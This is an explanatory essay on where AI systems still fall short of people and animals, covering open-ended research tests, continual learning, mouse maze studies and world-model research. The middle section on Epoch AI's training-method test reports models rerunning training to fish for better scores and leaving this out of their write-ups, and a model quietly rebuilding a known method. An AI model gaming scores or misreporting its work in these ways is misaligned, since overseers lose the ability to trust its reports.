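Reputation is almost entirely missing from the tests against people. Cicero's opponents couldn't see usernames, so they couldn't recognise a player who had betrayed them in an earlier game. The people in O'Neill and colleagues' study played one to six games each, without knowing which models they were facing. The vending contest lasted a simulated year, long enough for the rivals to learn about each other, but it had no human players.

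Cleaner fish deal with the same clients repeatedly, and they cheat less after a client chases them for it. People also warn each other about cheats. A fair test of AI models would have them play the same group of people for weeks under fixed names, with everyone free to share what they learn about each other. The people would learn each model's habits and adapt to exploit them, so a tactic that worked in early games might fail in later ones.

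## Can they do work whose goal or standard is left open?

A game of Diplomacy ends when somebody holds 18 supply centres, and a vending contest can be judged by comparing bank balances. A lot of skilled work leaves the goal or the standard open. A researcher has to choose a question worth answering, and a manager has to decide whether a plausible report is good enough to send. The most impressive results from AI so far are on problems where both the goal and the standard are already set.

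### A proof that a computer can check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies seeing that work.

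The proof was extremely hard to find, but nobody had to judge its quality because a computer program checked that each line followed from earlier ones, much as a validator checks the steps of a plan.

A reliable checker makes a large number of attempts far more useful. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and 10,000 agents make one attempt each. About ten will be right, and the checker will find them. Suppose instead that the only judge is a person who recognises every correct answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. That person will accept the ten right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. Adding more agents doesn't improve that chance, because the numbers of right and wrong answers grow in the same proportion.

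Mathematics also has open-ended parts, such as deciding which problems matter and which approaches look promising. People had chosen the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI's agents started on it. If Buckmaster is right about the method, people also helped choose the approach.

*Benchmarking Real Work* defines how "fuzzy" a task is by how hard it is to evaluate, for example because its goal is unclear. The paper puts little weight on trends in METR's time horizons because the tasks used to measure them include too few fuzzy ones.

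### What METR's staff thought of the models' ideas

METR's update of November 2026 partly addresses this objection. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to AI research. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

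The models are getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

An able outsider might also fail to design an evaluation that METR would use, because METR's staff know what they have already tried and what they need next. The philosophical task compares AI with people more directly, although philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good.

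### Inventing a training method

A new way of training AI models is easier to judge than a philosophical argument, because it can be measured by whether it raises a model's scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asks agents to invent such a method. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to improve on a strong existing method without internet access.

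Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement each model achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that the task allowed lowers Sol's result to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

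Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, and their reasoning shows they knew what they were doing. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A person would therefore have to check all the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

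The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models that came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Models that already had the idea still struggled to make it work, so thinking of it was only part of the difficulty.

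The test used only one human invention, which had already succeeded. Most ideas for new training methods fail, even those of good researchers. The models couldn't match that invention, but a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

A research project is more open than this, because the researcher also has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first published in July. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

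One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model, which can make its predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent concluded no signal could work after trying a few without success. David Africa called the experiments in the persona paper "bizarre, and hard to understand".

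But the engineering went very well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix one bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial ideas were also close to the human authors' ideas.

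They then dropped these ideas too soon. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, got disappointing results, and abandoned them within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

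The agents had plenty of warning that the papers were weak. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. That agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The main agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of collecting better data. They also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool that had given the early drafts favorable reviews. Both final papers ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

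Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more exciting claims and gave them up when the evidence was against them. They behaved better than the models in Epoch AI's test, where the models had a score to raise and ways to inflate it.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. With only two papers, the study can't show how often agents would succeed at research in general. A Nature report republished in Chinese, Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), includes the further objection that a harness with tighter controls would have fixed some of the failures. That is plausible for the page limit. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the problems recurred.

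### Work at an office

Most professional work is less ambitious than a NeurIPS paper. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that there were 11 tasks and six models. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

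The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but drew a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer produced a simple one.

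A score of 65% may overstate how much of the job the models did, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones and a person still has to find and fix what is wrong.

AI agents scored much lower on freelance work in 2025. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and 36% were incomplete or unusable files. Models have improved a lot since then, so these numbers are probably out of date. On a more recent test, Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5, according to OpenAI figures relayed by Latent Space. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the gap between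 their scores doesn't measure progress.

### Why is this work harder for them?

The most common explanation is that training rewards what a program can check. Developers improve models at mathematics and coding by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct solutions. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new direction for research. If this is the main cause, models should be strong wherever feedback is fast and reliable, and their judgement should improve once developers find a good way to reward it.

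The engineering results fit this well, since code either runs or crashes. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, the models failed despite having a numerical score. That score was much less useful for learning than a proof checker, because each experiment was slow and used up some of the 3,000 hours, and luck alone could raise the score.

Developers might be able to use AI reviewers like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study to reward good judgement in training. If models can recognise a weak paper more reliably than they can write a strong one, developers could train the writing model on the reviewers' verdicts. However, both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts as a perceptive one. Someone would first have to test the reviewers on good papers.

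Another possibility is that the models lack context. An employee knows which ideas have failed and what the boss dislikes, and much of this isn't written down. If so, a capable newcomer should make similar mistakes, and a model should improve sharply when given that information. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its staff's verdict on the evaluation designs could partly reflect this. But Fable 5.1 had the examples it needed for the chart, Fable 5 had the whole SDPO paper, and the agents that broke the page limit knew what it was. Context probably matters more for tasks inside a company than for these failures.

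The tests may also be too hard for most professionals. If so, models should do about as well as people on everyday work. This is partly true of the research tests. Very few people could write a paper fit for NeurIPS in six days, and the original authors had worked on their questions for months. NeurIPS reviewers are also inconsistent. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 isn't borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues would need a group of human researchers to work on the same questions for six days to show how much of the failure was due to the deadline.

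Epoch AI's staff do this kind of work all the time, so high standards don't explain the results there. A careful junior researcher who saw that 22% of the answers were missing would probably have checked the settings before calling it a discovery.

### Is the gap closing?

AI companies report that their models already take on some loosely specified research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work that Claude handled. Even if that figure is accurate, people could still be exercising most of the judgement, because choosing the project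 may count as a single decision, just like choosing the next small experiment.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. He estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He cites progress on a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, but allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. METR's evaluation task supports his view, since models went from clearly below the required standard to around it within a year.

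Naam reads the trend less favourably. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete for its staff grew much more slowly than in extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam and Todd could both be right. If one ability doubles every four months and another every eight, then after a year the first has grown eightfold and the second almost threefold. The second has improved quickly but still fallen further behind.

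Progress on work with an open standard is also easy to miss, because people tend to stop testing a task once a machine can do it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work, but the 65% doesn't include it.

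## Do they learn from experience as quickly and cheaply as animals do?

An employee whose chart comes back with corrections usually draws a better one next time, but an AI agent may repeat the mistake unless the correction has been saved. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) treat this as a basic defect of current AI, arguing that a model stops learning when its training ends, whereas an animal's brain keeps changing. The paper includes no experiments. Its argument is largely right about the network itself, but a model can also learn without changing the network.

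### Training, context and notes

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews the places where an AI system can store what it learns. Training stores it in the network's weights, its adjustable connections. A model can also learn from its context, the text it is given, including the conversation so far. Given a few sentences in an invented code with their translations, for example, it can often translate the next one. A harness can also save notes outside the network and put them into the context of a later job.

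| | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Expensive, and can damage older skills |
| Learning in context | Only the text in front of the model | Until the text is gone | Limited room, and uneven attention to long texts |
| Written notes | Files outside the network | As long as the harness keeps them | The model has to save the right things and find them again |

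An animal's brain changes as it learns, so it doesn't need a separate system to retain the lesson. A mouse that finds water can still use that knowledge days later without looking anything up. A language model with notes is more like a person with severe amnesia who keeps a diary. The diary works well for facts, such as a supplier's price, but reading a description of how to ride a bicycle doesn't give someone the skill.

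Notes can also omit the reason for a decision. Hou and colleagues mention that a model may later undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of earlier work left out why the change was made.

### Why developers don't let the network keep learning

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. Researchers described the problem in 1989, and it can occur even in a network with two weights.

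Suppose a network's weights *a* and *b* both start at zero, and the first task requires *a* + *b* = 10. Training raises both to 5. The second task requires *a* = 8 and doesn't involve *b*, so training raises *a* to 8 and leaves *b* at 5. The sum is now 13, so the network can no longer do the first task. It could have done both tasks with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, but training on the second task alone doesn't lower *b*.

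One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which in this case would push *b* down to 2. Some neuroscientists think hippocampal replay has a similar effect in animals. Hou and colleagues cite work in which mixing in a small amount of old text let models with up to 10 billion parameters learn from new text with almost no loss. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or reserve some weights for each new task.

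How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies, which may be very unlike its own. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Hou and colleagues review work that found reinforcement learning tends to reach the solution closest to what the model already does, and so causes less forgetting. For example, if a model could solve a new problem either by a method it sometimes uses or by one it almost never uses, reinforcement learning would mostly strengthen the familiar method, because the model tries it more often.

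These methods reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. In experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, further training on new instructions weakened reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models lost more. Some of the loss was superficial, since the models still had the knowledge but no longer used it properly.

Developers therefore mostly update models in large rounds, which they can test before release. Some experimental systems change their weights during use, so Amiri Golilarz and colleagues are wrong to say that no mechanism for this exists. But the agents in the main 2026 tests of learning on the job all had fixed weights.

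### Do agents get better at a job they repeat?

It is hard to tell whether an agent is learning or was good at the job from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running the same agent with and without its earlier experience. They calculate its gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

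In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with confusing labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

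The best system, published in June 2026, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of the job in its context. It gained 25.4%. The same model gained only 18.2% when it kept notes, and ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% while costing more than any other system. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, and they relied too much on the most recent questions.

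The 25.4% somewhat understates how well the agent learned, because no learner could know the database's quirks at the first question and so gain 100%. The performance of people doing the same jobs would be a better standard than the theoretical maximum. Still, memory systems designed for this purpose did worse than keeping everything, which suggests that choosing what to remember was a large part of the problem.

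*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on longer office jobs. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. Later assignments draw on files, preferences and methods from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

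Those figures understate how well the agents do on the assignments they reach, because an agent that fails one assignment also forfeits all the later ones. An agent that passed three quarters of the assignments it reached would finish all five in 0.75⁵, or 24%, of tasks and pass 46% of assignments overall. Opus 5's results were close to this, which is consistent with an agent that got no better or worse from one assignment to the next, but also with one that improved while the work got harder. Running each assignment without the earlier experience, as Asawa and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

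Notes can also interfere with each other. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a coding agent might learn a rule for fixing one kind of bug, save it in a shared memory and then receive it while working on a different kind. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, although deleting a bad note is much easier than repairing a network. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents deployed for long periods repeat errors and struggle with outdated information.

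### A mouse learns a maze

Mice can learn a complicated route in about an hour. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone overnight. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and one dead end gave a drop of water when a mouse poked its nose into the right place. All ten thirsty mice found the water within 34 minutes. After about ten rewards, they made nearly two thirds fewer wrong turns on the way there. Late in the night, about three quarters of their trips were perfect.

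The mice weren't just following their own scent. When Rosenberg and colleagues turned the maze around after several hours, a scent trail would have led to the wrong end. Three of the four mice they tested still went to the water first, and the fourth made only one visit to the wrong place.

A perfect trip requires six correct choices, each among three directions, so the mouse has to learn 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5, bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. In a common laboratory task, mice learn which way to turn a wheel depending on where a light appears. They have to learn only one bit, yet they need about 10,000 trials over several weeks and still make many mistakes.

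The ten rewards are only a small part of the mouse's experience. It makes about 2,000 decisions an hour in the maze, and it also learns from the ones that lead to no reward. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) studied this learning with a rearrangeable maze and computer models. The results suggest that mice do much of their learning before they find the first reward. Even mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus learned the route and remembered it for weeks, though they explored less efficiently and took longer to learn it.

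Mice seem to learn faster when we count rewards than when we count actions, so comparisons with AI should use the same unit for both. But an AI agent would need good notes to find its way through the maze in the dark and remember it weeks later, while mice can do both without notes.

### New games in a few minutes

People's learning is easier to compare directly with a machine's, because both can play the same game. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), 300 people played games from a set of 90. Most people learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action.

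They also tested Double DQN, a program that starts with no knowledge of games and learns by trial and error. It learned more than 100 times less efficiently than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficiently on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. A typical person solved all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double DQN needed 250,000 actions to solve two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million.

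Tsividis and colleagues then built a program called EMPA that learned about as fast as people. EMPA infers the rules of a game, tests what happens when it brings objects together, and plans using the rules it has inferred so far. On 79 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in either direction. But its designers had given it a language for describing objects, collisions and goals, as well as a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to recognise them. Its success suggests that people learn new games quickly largely because they already know a lot about how games and objects work.

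The same is probably true of recent language models. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person in ARC-AGI-3, but it had first been trained on an enormous amount of text. A child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

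A child also learns from sights, touch and people's reactions, which a word count leaves out. A model learns far more from its text than a 12-year-old knows, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and medicine. The ratio would be smaller if the child had to learn all of that too. But this seems very unlikely to account for a factor of 100,000, because children learn to speak fluently without hearing or reading trillions of words.

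### Did evolution do the animal's training?

A mouse may learn a maze in an hour only because its ancestors spent millions of years in tunnels. If evolution was part of the mouse's training, a fair comparison with AI should count it, just as it counts the text a model is trained on.

There is good evidence that inherited knowledge matters. Rosenberg and colleagues' mice preferred to keep going forward and to alternate left and right turns as they explored, which helped them avoid places they had just visited. These preferences were almost identical in all 19 mice that explored the maze, and the researchers suggest that they may be innate. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* similarly reports that mice had to learn the layout of a new arena but didn't have to learn by trial and error that a short escape route is better than a long one.

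The mice's slow learning in the light-and-wheel task also supports the objection. If mice were fast learners in general, they should have mastered a one-bit rule at once. They seem to learn fast when evolution has prepared them for the task, and very slowly otherwise.

But a mouse can't have inherited the route to the water, and genes can pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has little to do with the brain. A large language model's weights take up hundreds of times as much space. The genome can contain instructions for building a good learner, along with some useful habits and expectations, but not a large store of detailed knowledge.

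A short set of instructions may still have taken a lot of trial and error to find. Evolution tested an enormous number of animals, and nobody knows how to convert their lives and deaths into an equivalent amount of text, so there is no agreed answer to whether a mouse or a model needed more training in total. It is easier to compare how much experience each needs after birth or after its first training. Language models need vastly more experience than children to learn language. After that training, the best models can learn a simple game in as few moves as people do, but they are poor at retaining what they learn.

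### Children and machines in the same arena

In the Animal-AI environment, people and machines take tests that psychologists developed for animals. The player moves around a simulated arena and has to collect food, which may be behind a wall, inside a tunnel or out of reach without a tool. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared how 52 children aged six to ten and 30 programs from a 2019 competition performed on 40 tasks.

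Children earned 61% of the possible points on average, and the programs earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at simply walking to food or choosing between rewards. The children were clearly better at everything else, including going round obstacles and remembering where food had disappeared, though both groups did badly at using tools. Some programs could find food in an ordinary arena but did much worse when the walls and floor had unusual colours, which didn't affect the children.

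The children had twice as much time per task but much less practice. They watched a two-minute video and could play some tutorial rounds. The competition's winner, a program called Trrrrr, had trained for 70 million steps. Neither the children nor Trrrrr had seen the test tasks.

Even training on the test tasks themselves didn't guarantee success. *The Animal-AI Environment* reports that after 25 million steps of this training, one standard learning program, Dreamer-v3, would have come 25th of 64 in the competition. Another, PPO, would have come 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random. A different order of training tasks might have helped, and the competition's winner was a modified version of PPO.

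In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena without special training. The models solved many of the simplest tasks but scored close to zero on most of the harder ones, and the children did better throughout.

The test was harder for the models than for the children. A model wrote a short list of moves and saw one still picture after carrying them out, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss food beside it. It could submit at most 30 lists per task. The children could also learn from one task to the next, but to save money, the models were given no memory of earlier tasks. These models are more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones could do. A good retest would let a model see continuously and keep its memory through all 40 tasks.

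### What does a game cost?

ARC Prize tried to compare the cost of learning in GPT-6 Astra and in people. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. A person's brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, which would cost 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Those two figures measure different things. Astra's bill is what a customer pays, so it has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as energy. The 0.6 cents covers only the energy used by the brain. Astra also played all 55 semi-private games, while a person attempted about nine per session.

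What people were paid is a fairer comparison with what a customer is billed. Testers received a fixed $115 per session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they solved. They finished only 42% of their attempts on the public games. If they did about as well on the semi-private ones, each solved game cost around $35 in pay, and Astra's run, at about $342 per game, was roughly ten times as expensive.

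The gap in energy use alone is probably much larger. ARC Prize doesn't report how much electricity Astra used, but if electricity made up just 1% of the bill, at the same 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra used 17 kilowatt-hours per game. A person's brain used about 0.003 kilowatt-hours, some 5,000 times less. The true share could be higher or lower than 1%, but it would have to be tiny for Astra to match the brain.

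Poor memory made Astra's learning more expensive. With only its notes, its best run cost $26,098 and still scored much lower. On games that it solved both ways, keeping its earlier reasoning roughly halved the amount of text it had to process. With notes alone, the run with no reasoning effort was the most expensive, at $49,791, because reasoning less did not save money if the model had to play for longer.

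These sums exclude the cost of training Astra and of raising and educating a person. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, because every copy of the model starts with the same knowledge. Agents can also copy each other's notes. A mouse that has learned a maze can't pass on the route this way, so each new mouse has to explore the maze itself.

### Learning with a body

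AI systems have also begun to do useful physical work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on one factory job, where the parts and movements are fairly predictable.

General-purpose language models can control a body too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance could move that score by about ten points either way.

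Success rates like these don't measure how much practice a system needed or whether it would do better the next day. To compare a robot with an animal, researchers could give the robot an unfamiliar object to handle, count its attempts until it succeeded reliably, and test it again a few weeks later. Reliability also matters more in a factory than in a game. If each part is a separate attempt, a 96% success rate leaves someone to deal with 40 failures in every 1,000 parts.

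## Do organisms have something that AI systems lack in principle?

Better engineering could cut those 40 failures in 1,000 to four. But some researchers argue that living things have certain abilities that no amount of engineering could give to AI on ordinary computers.

### A new use for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no computer program can be fully intelligent in the general sense. They rely on the idea of an affordance, which is anything in the surroundings that helps or hinders an agent in reaching its goals. A step allows climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

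1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, as when somebody plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another. An engine block can power a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, but knowing that it works as a paperweight doesn't reveal that it can crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only combine, and draw conclusions from, categories that its designers supplied directly or through its training.
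4. Algorithms therefore can't discover truly new uses, whereas organisms can.

Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm to a child with Lego bricks, who can build endless things but only from the pieces in the box. A child who also has scissors and sticky tape can make pieces that nobody planned. Roli and colleagues point to Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve. Some become predators or parasites, but they can live only on things the programmers had made usable as food. They argue that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity.

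The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list all the sentences that people will write next year, but a translation program will be able to translate most of them, because it only needs a method for handling each sentence when it arrives. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts break against such things. A programmer would once have had to enter those facts by hand, but a language model has learned a vast number of such facts from text and can combine them in ways that nobody has written down.

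They would reply that the training data and the designers' choice of what to reward still fix the model's possibilities. That is true in a sense, but the limit may be too loose to matter. Each screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, so the set of possible screens is fixed in advance, at 16⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁴⁹³². GPT-6 Astra still wrote a route-finding program for a maze game and extended it when guards appeared. The programming language was fixed too, but it can express any procedure a computer can carry out, including those nobody has thought of yet.

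Astra's success counts against the claim that a program can't make tools for a situation its designers never described. But its training data probably included text about mazes and guards, so the success doesn't prove that a program can find a use unlike anything in human writing, which few people ever do either.

The argument also depends on organisms doing more than recombining what they already have. But a crow solves a new problem with the muscles, senses and habits it was born with or has learned. Roli and colleagues cite the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model can capture everything a living system might do. They accept, though, that programs can model some, and perhaps most, of an organism's behaviour. So even if Rosen was right, they would still have to show that programs can't improvise.

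They also claim that mathematical discovery depends on insights no algorithm can have, which is easier to test. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, describing his work as stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against their claim, though weaker if people supplied the key method.

A direct test of physical improvisation would give robots and people the same household objects and a problem that can be solved only by using an object in an unfamiliar way. The robot results in the previous section aren't such a test, because picking car parts is a familiar job. Roli and colleagues also concede that observers may be unable to tell real agency from a good imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They still prefer their theory because it also explains how organisms maintain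 and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but it doesn't predict which tasks a machine will fail.

### Does predicting text produce a world model?

Yann LeCun and others object to how language models learn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites LeCun's 2022 proposal among those for systems that explicitly learn how their environment changes, instead of which words tend to occur together. The case against language models can be put like this:

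1. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word.
2. Very different mechanisms can make the same predictions, and some are just collections of shortcuts that work in familiar cases.
3. Coping with an unfamiliar case requires a world model.
4. A language model can therefore predict extremely well and still have no world model to rely on when things change.

Some critics go further and say that prediction can never produce a world model. Researchers can test this by training networks on small artificial worlds and examining their internal activity. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as having a world model if researchers can recover a relevant fact about the world from its internal activity and the network uses that fact in its predictions. Researchers look for the fact by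 training a probe, a small separate program that tries to read it from the activity. They then alter the activity to check whether the network uses the fact.

The best-known case is Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the rules or a view of the board. Its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a copy trained without games that started with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

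A probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity so that the probe read a white disc as black, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes later work that did the same with a much simpler edit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board layouts in seven language models they trained on the game.

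So prediction can produce a world model, at least of a board with 64 squares.

### Kepler without Newton

Good predictions don't guarantee that the network has learned the right model, however. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it a little more, to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is proportional to

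*m*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. They got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it did not depend on distance.

They also tested networks trained on Othello. When they trained one to draw the board, its drawings often had discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, as if it had tracked only what it needed for the next move. What the networks learned from the game was incomplete, but it still helped with a new task, judging which colour had more discs on the board, which predicting legal moves never required. A network with earlier training on the game got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

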